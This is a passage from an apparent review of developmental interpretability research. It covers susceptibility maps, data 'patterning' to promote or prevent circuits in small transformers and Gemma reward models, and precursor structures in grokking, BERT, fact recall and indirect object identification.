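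The attachment at the expressed end is easy to explain, because ordinary single spaces between words are already there and differ only slightly from spaces that follow one or two others. The attachment at the suppressed end is harder to explain, because the tokens in that part of the body are newlines.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed some structure, possibly spread over many heads, that distinguishes spacing tokens and counts them. Counting would help predict code, where neighbouring lines often have the same indentation. The team also calculated each head's average susceptibility for runs of spacing tokens of different minimum lengths. The averages changed with length, which supports the fin without relying on UMAP.

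However, a head's response could change with the length of a run of spaces without the head counting them. If a head spread its attention over recent tokens, spaces would make up a larger proportion of those tokens as the run continued, and the head's output would change accordingly. A better test would be whether the model predicts that an eight-space indent will end after exactly eight spaces, and which heads it needs to do so. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) later showed that changes to the training data can stunt the fin, but the fin's mechanism is still unknown.

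It is also unclear how important the fin is in the model. A plot of the first three principal components doesn't show it, and its tokens form a dense group near the suppressed end. The information that separates them must therefore lie mostly in the other 13 components, which account for only 1.6% of the variation. UMAP can reveal small but consistent differences, but it can also make them look like main features of the model.

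### Distortions and other seeds

No method can draw 16 dimensions accurately in two or three. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods fairly well, but it distorts distances between groups that are far apart and largely evens out differences in density. Wang and colleagues refer readers to Chari and Pachter's *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023) for a fuller account of these problems in biology. On the map of the language model, the bends in the body and the width of the gap around the spacing cluster should not be taken literally.

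The team redrew the maps with the number of neighbours set from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored anything that did not appear in every version. Changing how tightly UMAP could pack the points made little difference. The main groups are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the settings. But these checks can't establish what a group means, so the averages and principal components are better evidence than the maps.

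Three more runs of the same model, with different initial weights and data order, produced very similar maps. The same patterns tended to gather in the same places, the bands reappeared, and every run developed a spacing fin, even though the heads that form the induction circuit differ between runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall organisation may follow from the architecture and the data, while each head's function depends on the seed.

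The fin's development varied more between seeds. In seed 2, as in the original run, a group of spacing tokens separated from the main body, but the maps of seeds 3 and 4 show no such separation. The team used the same four checkpoints for every seed, so a brief separation could have happened between two of them. If it didn't, two of the four models reached the same final structure without one, so the separation isn't necessary for forming a fin.

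The team compared the maps by eye and did not study the three extra runs as closely as the first. The runs also share an architecture, a dataset and a tokenizer, so their similarity doesn't show that other language models have the same "body plan".

The fin probably depends heavily on the tokenizer. Pythia's tokenizer has special tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a Pythia model can receive a deep indent as a single token. It would have much less need to track a long row of spaces and might never develop a fin like this one.

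### Susceptibility clusters in Pythia

The model is also far simpler than the ones people use, with only two layers and no MLPs. *Towards Spectroscopy* looks for similar structure in the Pythia models, beginning with the 14-million-weight version. The paper takes 60,000 token sequences from each of the same 13 kinds of text and computes a susceptibility vector of 32 numbers for each of the 780,000 sequences.

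The larger study uses UMAP only for illustration. It removes the tendency of all the components to respond together, the source of the long axis in the smaller model's map, by shifting each vector to an average of zero. It then links each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer ones, and searches for groups whose links mostly stay inside the group. The measure for this is conductance. For a group $S$ that contains less than half of the total link weight, it is

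$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\text{vol}(S)}$$

where $w(S,\bar S)$ is the weight of the links from the group to everything else, and $\text{vol}(S)$ adds up the weights of all the links at each of its points. If the links at a group's points have a total weight of 200 and links with a weight of 20 lead outside, its conductance is 0.1. A small random group has a conductance close to 1, because almost all its links lead outside.

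The search starts from a random token and finds the group around it with the lowest conductance. It rejects groups that have fewer than 20 members or include nearly every token it can reach, removes the tokens it has processed, and starts again from another token. This produced the 510 clusters.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters contain different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names that follow a multiplication sign. Four-space indents and eight-space indents also have separate clusters. These examples are good evidence that susceptibilities reflect more than the token's identity.

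The comparison with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is weaker evidence than the match rate of about half suggests. The SAEs came from the Pythia model with 70 million weights, because none were available for the smaller one. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the target token in at least 80% of the examples from a cluster. A feature that responds to every "and" could pass this test, and one feature does match three clusters of "and". Another matches both indentation clusters. A match therefore does not mean that the SAE's features separate tokens in the same way as the clusters. According to the paper, the rate also needs cautious interpretation because several SAE features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster.

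A control experiment tested whether the clusters depend on the loss landscape. It replaced the usual samples with weights that had plain random noise added. This produced 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied on average, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The landscape therefore adds information, but random noise alone also reveals a good deal of structure.

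The team recalculated the susceptibilities of the same token sequences in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters from the smallest model had conductances well below 1 in all five, so the larger models also respond to these groups of tokens in distinctive ways.

However, new searches found fewer clusters in the larger models, with 358 in the model with 31 million weights and 249 in the one with 1.4 billion. Most of the patterns had already been found in the smallest model. A larger model has presumably learned more, so the method is probably missing much of its structure. The paper suggests this is because sampling gets harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and clusters blur when a model responds to more patterns. The results from the larger models make it less likely that the map of the 3-million-weight model shows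 something peculiar to tiny networks, but they do not show that researchers could use the method to find an unknown mechanism in a large model.

*Towards Spectroscopy* also examines only finished models. Its theory predicts that a model's response to a pattern should be close to zero early in training and grow as the model develops structure for it, but the evidence it cites for this comes from the 3-million-weight model. Researchers could test the prediction on Pythia's public checkpoints, but this would take a lot of computation. For the largest model, computing the susceptibilities at a single checkpoint took up to five days on 40 GPUs.

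## Changing the training data to change which structure forms

The LLC curve and the map of susceptibilities both changed while the induction circuit formed. To find out which of these changes, if any, caused the others, researchers have to alter one thing during training and see what happens. Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the architecture with the smeared key. Training data are more practical to alter, because developers already choose them.

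The most direct design is a forked run, in which researchers continue training two copies of the same checkpoint but change one factor, such as the data, for one of them. The copies have the same history, so any later difference must come from that factor or from chance. Repeating each continuation with several data orders shows how much is due to chance. Researchers can also start the same intervention at different steps to look for a critical period, a stretch of training in which the intervention has an effect that it doesn't have earlier or later.

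Wang and Murfet changed the data starting at the first training step instead of forking a run, and used susceptibilities to calculate which changes to make. They call the method patterning.

### Calculating a change to the data

Let $\mu$ be a list of numbers that describe a model's internal structure. In the language model there is one number per attention head, which measures how much the average loss rises when random perturbations change that head's weights. Let $h$ be a list of how much of each kind of text, or each individual token in context, the training data contain. The susceptibility matrix $\chi$ has a row for each head and a column for each kind of text, and each entry gives the change in one head's number per unit of added text. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor,

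$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

This equation predicts a structural change from a change to the data. For patterning, researchers choose the structural change they want and solve for the data:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix. There are usually far more tokens than heads, so many data changes would achieve the same target, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. If no data change can achieve the target, it gives the one that comes closest.

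Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and the data include recipes and code. One more unit of recipes raises A's number by 3 and B's by 2, while one more unit of code raises A's by 2 and B's by 3. The goal is to raise A's number by 1 and leave B's alone. Adding a third of a unit of recipes would raise A's by 1, but it would also raise B's by about 0.67. With two heads and two kinds of text, the pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse:

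$$dh = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding 0.6 units of recipes and removing 0.4 units of code changes A's number by 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1 and B's by 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.

Moving the heads in opposite directions takes a larger change in the data than moving them together. Raising both numbers by 1 takes only 0.2 more units of each kind of text, but raising A's by 1 and lowering B's by 1 takes one more unit of recipes and one less unit of code. This matters in the real model, where the heads' responses are nearly all alike.

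It also makes the calculation sensitive to measurement error. If both 2s in the matrix were measured as 2.5, the same target would seem to require 1.09 more units of recipes and 0.91 fewer of code. That change would actually raise A's number by 1.45 and lower B's by 0.55. A good estimate of $\chi$ need not give a good estimate of its pseudoinverse, as Elliott and Murfet warn in their primer on the theory, *Susceptibilities and patterning* (2026), and Wang, Donoway and Murfet note in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A standard correction limits the influence of the weakest responses.

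The matrix can also be split into paired patterns, one across heads and one across the data, each pair with a strength $\sigma$. In the example, one pair links both heads to both kinds of text with strength 5, and the other links the difference between the heads to the difference between the texts with strength 1. When the target is a single head pattern $u$, the solution is simply the data pattern $v$ paired with it:

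$$dh = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,v$$

All of this describes small perturbations around a trained model's current weights. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that such perturbations are different from what a network does when training continues, and that susceptibilities are measured without independent continued training runs to show whether a response is reproducible. Only retraining can show whether the calculated data change has the intended effect.

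### Promoting and preventing the induction circuit

In the two-layer language model, the second principal component of the susceptibilities pairs the induction circuit with induction patterns, which score negatively on it. Wang and Murfet could therefore change the circuit just by reweighting tokens according to their scores on this component.

They used the finished original model to score about 4,000 steps' worth of training text. They then trained new models on this text, repeating it for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 for tokens scoring below −2, kept the normal weight for tokens scoring above 0, and used an intermediate weight for those in between. They trained four models with each multiplier.

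With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The normal models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, although nobody had targeted them separately.

The experiment also helps explain why the map thickened. Wang and Murfet analysed one model per condition this way. The second component accounted for 2.96% of the variation with normal weights but only 0.98% with a multiplier of 0. So the thickening seems to depend on the circuit, or at least on training with the tokens that produce it.

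When the induction circuit failed to form, the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed. The models with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original text, so forming the circuit earlier did not improve the model overall.

Much of the main result could be predicted without any theory. If repeated pairs don't count towards the loss, induction heads do little to reduce it, so training is unlikely to produce them. Aoyama and colleagues had already seen them fail to form when repetition was unreliable. The obvious control would be to find repeated pairs with a simple rule and change their weight by the same amounts, but Wang and Murfet don't report one. Their experiment shows that the second component picks out suitable tokens, but not that it does so better than a simple rule would.

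The calculation also took roughly 500 times as much compute as training the model. Measuring enough susceptibilities for this experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, in which the model processes one passage without updating its weights, while training takes the equivalent of about 15 million. Another limitation is that the measurements came from a model that already had the circuit. Wang and Murfet hope that patterning could one day keep dangerous structures from forming, including ones that simple filtering of hazardous data would miss, but with this procedure developers would first have to train a model that contained the structure.

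### When the same examples help or harm

Giving more weight to certain tokens can make the circuit form sooner, but only at the right time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair by 4, but only during a single 500-step window, which began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order, so each one in effect branched off from the normal run when its window opened.

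In the normal run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the windows starting at steps 0 and 1,000 delayed the heads or kept them from forming stably. The window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. Later windows made the heads form earlier, as early as step 5,000. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction scores rose sharply while the extra weight was still in place.

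This is the best evidence in these studies for a critical period in the formation of a language model's circuit, but it appears to rest on one run per window, so some of the differences could be chance. The delay from early windows also seems to conflict with Wang and Murfet's result, where extra weight from the first step made the heads form earlier. They kept the extra weight on throughout training and applied it to a different selection of tokens. Early emphasis may delay the circuit only if it stops before the circuit can form, but neither experiment tested this.

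Lee and colleagues chose these windows to test a theory of how the influence of training examples changes. They define the influence of one example on another as

$$\text{influence}(i,j) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two examples, and the covariance is over the same kind of random weight perturbations that researchers use for susceptibilities. A negative value means that more weight on the first example should reduce the loss on the second. Standard methods of data attribution, which trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, usually calculate influence only once, at the end of training.

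Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner is moving from solution U to solution V, with probability $\pi_U$ on one and $\pi_V$ on the other. The covariance then has two parts. The first is the average covariance within each solution. The second comes from the switch itself:

$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ under solution U. If V reduces the loss on both examples by 2, this part is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 when the two solutions are equally probable, but only 0.36 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Influence should therefore peak partway through a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the solutions differ most. It can also change sign, because an example that helps under one solution may be harmful under the other.

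Both effects appeared in a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. While it was learning what animals have in common, training on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it had to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. To check this, the team retrained the network with "dog" removed for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different times. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt the network's learning of "cat" the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. An attribution method that added up influence over the whole run could miss both effects, because they would partly cancel.

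The evidence from language models is less clear. In the Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the influence of induction patterns on each other began to strengthen around step 128, continued for about 30,000 steps and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but later interfered with each other. In the 3-million-parameter model, the influence between induction tokens strengthened slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then much faster, around when extra weight began to help.

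Singh and colleagues found that the induction circuit has parts that multiply together, which may be another reason for the timing. Until some of these parts have grown, the gradient is so small that making it 4 times larger has little effect. This explains why early windows might do nothing, but not why they would cause a delay. Lee and colleagues attribute the delay to interference between induction tokens early in training.

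### Choosing between two rules for brackets

In the induction experiments, the researchers changed the weight of tokens that were clearly related to induction. Wang and Murfet's second experiment is a harder test because the model could reach perfect accuracy on the training data with either of two rules.

The task, taken from Li and colleagues (2025), is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, `(()())` is correct and `()))))` is not. The training data leave out sequences such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A model can therefore fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while a model that counts accepts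 them and scores close to 0.

Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory predicts that the one with the lower LLC will win. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would change the two LLCs by different amounts. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in overall size, the data change that favours nesting is approximately

$$dh \propto \chi^{\text{count}} - \chi^{\text{nest}}$$

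To favour the nesting rule, an example gets more weight if it raises the counting rule's LLC more than the nesting rule's. To favour counting, the weighting is reversed.

The team measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 existing models and compared the three models that scored highest on the omitted sequences with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of incorrect sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end and should make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind, tend to have closing brackets ahead of opening ones for much of their length, and should make counting more complex. The team generated thousands of each kind, substituted them for some of the other incorrect sequences, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

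| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when trained with more "almost nested" sequences. With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned nesting, though far from all. Because the two datasets had opposite effects, removing some of the original sequences can't alone explain the results.

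Adding sequences that narrowly fail to be nested would have steered the model away from learning nesting. The calculation seems useful here because someone who wanted a model to learn nesting might well add such sequences, on the grounds that hard examples teach the rule.

The results confirmed only half of the explanation. When the team recalculated the LLCs of 15 existing models, "almost nested" sequences raised them for models that checked nesting and hardly changed them for models that counted, as planned. "Almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules. The drop was much larger for nesting, so the balance still shifted towards nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a theory that covers only small changes.

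Even so, this is some of the more direct evidence that a Bayesian theory can be useful for understanding ordinary training, because the direction of the LLC gap correctly predicted which rule would become more common under gradient descent. But the models had only two or three layers, the task had two known solutions, and the researchers could start from models that had already learned each one.

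The method also depends on different mechanisms having different susceptibilities, even when they give the same answers. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, using simple abstract computers whose mechanisms are known exactly. They proved that if a machine keeps accepted and rejected inputs in separate internal states, parts of its susceptibility matrix have an unusually simple form. All the machines they examined gave correct answers on the same test inputs, but only those that separated the inputs in this way had that form.

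### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to change the spacing fin, the part of the language model's map that arranges spaces by how many others precede them. They edited the training text by hand, without using susceptibilities. First they replaced each run of spaces with a single space and retrained the model. On the new map, the tokens from the fin had spread towards one end of the body, and long runs no longer joined the body in an orderly way. The retrained model's loss was slightly higher than the original model's on the original text but nearly the same on the edited text, so the damage seems to have been limited to runs of spaces.

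Then they tried to create a new structure by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model's map had a new fin, which arranged brackets by how many others came before them. The model's loss on the original text hardly changed.

The first result is more convincing than the second because the team drew the map with the missing fin from the original text, so readers can compare it with the original model's map. They drew the map with the new fin from edited text full of long bracket runs, and the published maps do not show how the original model responds to that text. Some of the new fin might therefore come from using this unusual text to draw the map, rather than from training on it.

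### A test in larger models

*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) applies the method to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. This is the method's first use outside small models and artificial tasks. Developers train reward models on pairs of answers with one marked as better. That answer is often the longer one, and reward models tend to overgeneralize from this and favor long, heavily formatted answers.

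Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion parameters, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs. They used the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench instead of numbers for individual heads. In the Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one. In the Normal part, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. They calculated a weight for each training pair, chosen to raise the loss on the Easy part and lower it on the other two, then retrained the model with these weights.

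Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy part, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the model relied less on style, since style gives the right answer in the Easy part.

This time there was a comparison with a simple rule, which changed the weights of pairs according to length alone. The rule overshot, leaving accuracy higher on the Hard part than on the Easy part, and it reduced performance on a second benchmark much more than the calculated weights did. The calculated weights therefore contained useful information beyond length.

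As a side effect, they also lowered accuracy in the Easy part from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced this mostly to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on the Hard part. With 15 targets instead of three, the drop shrank to 1.7 percentage points, but the gain on the Hard part was smaller and accuracy on the second benchmark fell further.

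The changes were far too large for the linear theory to guarantee anything. The team used the theory to choose the direction of the change and found its size by trial and error. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the team swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. The team used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, and consulted the second benchmark when choosing settings, so neither was a held-out test.

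Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the same weights worked almost equally well on Gemma models with about 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, raising accuracy on the Hard part by 16.0 and 13.6 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points. Developers might therefore be able to calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger model from the same family.

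*Patterning in Practice* shows that the calculation can be useful in a model thousands of times larger than the one with the induction circuit. But the team targeted benchmark losses, which measure behaviour, and did not check which heads or circuits changed. The smaller model, with 3 million weights, is still the only language model in which researchers have used patterning to promote or prevent a known circuit.

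## Internal structures that form before the behaviour they support

In the two-layer language model, second-layer heads began to read from previous-token heads well before the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. Researchers have studied similar delays in a small network that learns arithmetic and in language models that learn grammar, facts about people, and which of two names should come next.

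An internal structure that appears before a behaviour, called a precursor, can be related to that behaviour in several ways. The behaviour may depend on the structure, in which case preventing the structure from forming should also prevent the behaviour. The structure may only come earlier, in which case the behaviour would develop without it. Or the structure may make the behaviour worse at first and help only once another part of the model has developed.

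### Grokking: gradual growth behind a sudden jump

A network that "groks" learns its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network between these two points.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. It trained for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

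The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In outline, it does the following:

1. It represents each input number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the values for $a$ and $b$ to get the sine and cosine of the angle for $a+b$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
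3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

4. It adds up these scores, with different strengths, for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right answer.

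The loss rose considerably when the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. To compute the restricted loss at a checkpoint, they kept only the five frequencies in the output. This loss falls as the algorithm improves. To compute the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums. This loss is low while the network relies on memorized answers, and it rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

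| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before performance on new sums improved. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when the network shed what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which favours the circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks did not grok.

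The ablations show that the finished network depends on the circuit. The precursor here is an early version of the mechanism that later produces the answers, so it naturally forms first. Its long growth without any improvement in the test score is more interesting.

Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only after training, because they had to find the five frequencies in the final network. They say that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would happen, and that the measures are specific to small networks on this one task.

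Language-model pretraining may not work the same way. The arithmetic network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, so memorising them worked well early in training. A language model trains on far more data and makes far fewer passes over it. Barez and colleagues also mention differences in weight decay, and say that no study has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. The delay can disappear even in arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the losses on training sums and new sums fell together.

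### Syntactic attention before grammatical judgement

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for a delay of this kind in BERT, a 12-layer masked language model. BERT fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend from "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", while another attends from "nests" to its verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measured it by using the heads' attention to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, then calculating how often the predictions matched the annotations in a collection of newspaper articles.

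The behavioural measure was BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

To date the changes, they looked for the point at which each curve bends upwards most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

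where $f(t)$ is the score at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. For example, if a score rises by 0.01 in the 5,000 steps before $t$ and by 0.20 in the 5,000 steps after, the value at $t$ is 0.19.

In all three seeds, BERT's loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop, so the delay was less than about 10,000 steps. The changes were also sudden under continuous measures, so scoring by accuracy did not create them.

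This order of events doesn't show that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Across seeds, models with stronger syntactic attention were not better at language tasks, which was a reason to doubt that it mattered. The team therefore changed the training loss to discourage or encourage it:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

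| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sharp rise clearly occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need syntactic attention to develop grammatical abilities. Like the smeared-key experiment, this is stronger evidence than an ablation of the finished model.

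"Necessary" is still slightly too strong. An accuracy of 0.67 is well above chance, and the team acknowledges that the model eventually represents some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also makes it harder for BERT to use the words most closely related to a hidden one, whether or not any heads specialise, and this loss of information may cause some of the damage. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP accuracy, so more of it is not enough to produce better grammar.

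A short period of suppression helped slightly. When the team lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and rose more sharply than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was a little lower, although this advantage faded with longer training. The team thinks that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which BERT learns at around step 6,000 if the penalty is on. Lifting the penalty while BERT was learning that strategy produced the worst models on every measure. When the team lifted the penalty later still, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never came. This structure seems to have a critical period, as induction heads may too.

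Researchers had already found syntactic heads in trained BERT models in 2019, so Chen and colleagues knew what to measure before they trained their own. Unlike the frequencies in the arithmetic network, this measure does not depend on results from the end of the same run. But they identified the two breaks afterwards, and the formula can't date a break until at least $\Delta$ steps after it. With a $\Delta$ of 5,000 steps, much of the delay could be over by then.

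### Recall circuits and the plateau before facts

A language model may learn what kind of word follows "holds a degree in" before it learns which subject a particular person studied. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer with 44 million weights makes this transition.

The researchers trained the model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A biography might include the fact that James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics. Since the attributes are random, the model can reliably predict "Statistics" only by storing that fact. The researchers tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen with each person's name, so memorising whole sentences would not help.

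The behavioural measure was the loss on the attributes. If there are 100 possible subjects and the model has learned nothing about the person, its best prediction gives each subject a probability of 1/100, for a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Averaging the corresponding loss over all six attributes gives the no-knowledge baseline. The model reached the baseline quickly, stayed there for a long plateau, and then gradually learned facts about individuals.

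Earlier studies of fully trained models had suggested that recall happens in three stages: an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, MLPs use the full name to look up facts about the person, and a later attention layer retrieves the fact needed to continue the sentence. In the new model, attention between the parts of a name developed within a few hundred training steps. The model's attention to the name when it predicted an attribute rose throughout the loss plateau.

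This could explain the plateau. When the model gets "Statistics" wrong, training can improve how it processes "James Frida Zhu" only if attention connects the two. Otherwise, the correction is spread over irrelevant words.

To test the explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved its checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but throughout training they replaced its attention patterns with those that a saved checkpoint produced on the same text. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than those from earlier in it.

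Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were the exception, slowing learning even more than an untrained model's patterns. At those steps, the model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and very little to the name. This helps it match the baseline but makes it harder to learn facts about individuals.

The experiment shows that the attention patterns control how quickly the model learns facts. It doesn't rule out learning without them, and Zucchet and colleagues think slow progress would still be possible. They also say their analysis of which words receive attention is purely correlational. There is therefore stronger evidence that some useful attention circuit forms during the plateau than that it is exactly the circuit they describe.

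The delay has no fixed length. It grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and it also depended on how often each person appeared. To vary this, the team made the probability of choosing the $i$-th person proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, however many people there were. This is likely because the model can form the circuit from the people it sees most often and then use it for everyone else. At higher $\alpha$, the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

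But the model learns about the rarest people last, so an uneven mixture slows learning after the plateau. When the team instead changed the mixture during training, starting with a small group of people and later switching to the whole population, the model learned more facts than with any fixed mixture they tried.

As soon as the model began to recall facts about people in the training data, it also began to make confident, incorrect predictions about people who were not in that data.

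The three phases appeared in models of several sizes, and even in a model that used recurrence, an older way of carrying information through a text, instead of attention. But most of the other experiments used a single seed, and all of them used artificial biographies. The team can only speculate that similar plateaus occur in ordinary pretraining, where many other kinds of learning would hide them in the overall loss. They also identified this precursor in hindsight, because their description of the circuit came from finished models and the best attention patterns came from a run that had already passed the plateau.

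### When copying makes a model worse than chance

Performance can also get worse while the parts it will later depend on are still developing. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such a dip in Pythia models on the indirect object identification task.

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". To predict it, a model has to choose the name that appears only once. In fully trained models, some attention heads copy names from the text towards the output, while others suppress the repeated name.

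Dahiya and Blondin measured the model's preference between the two names as

$$\text{LD} = \ln p(\text{correct name}) - \ln p(\text{repeated name})$$

and its accuracy as the share of sentences for which this number is positive. Accuracy started near 50%, the level of chance. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, it fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. The lowest values were 29.3% in the model with 410 million weights and 36.3% in the one with 1 billion.

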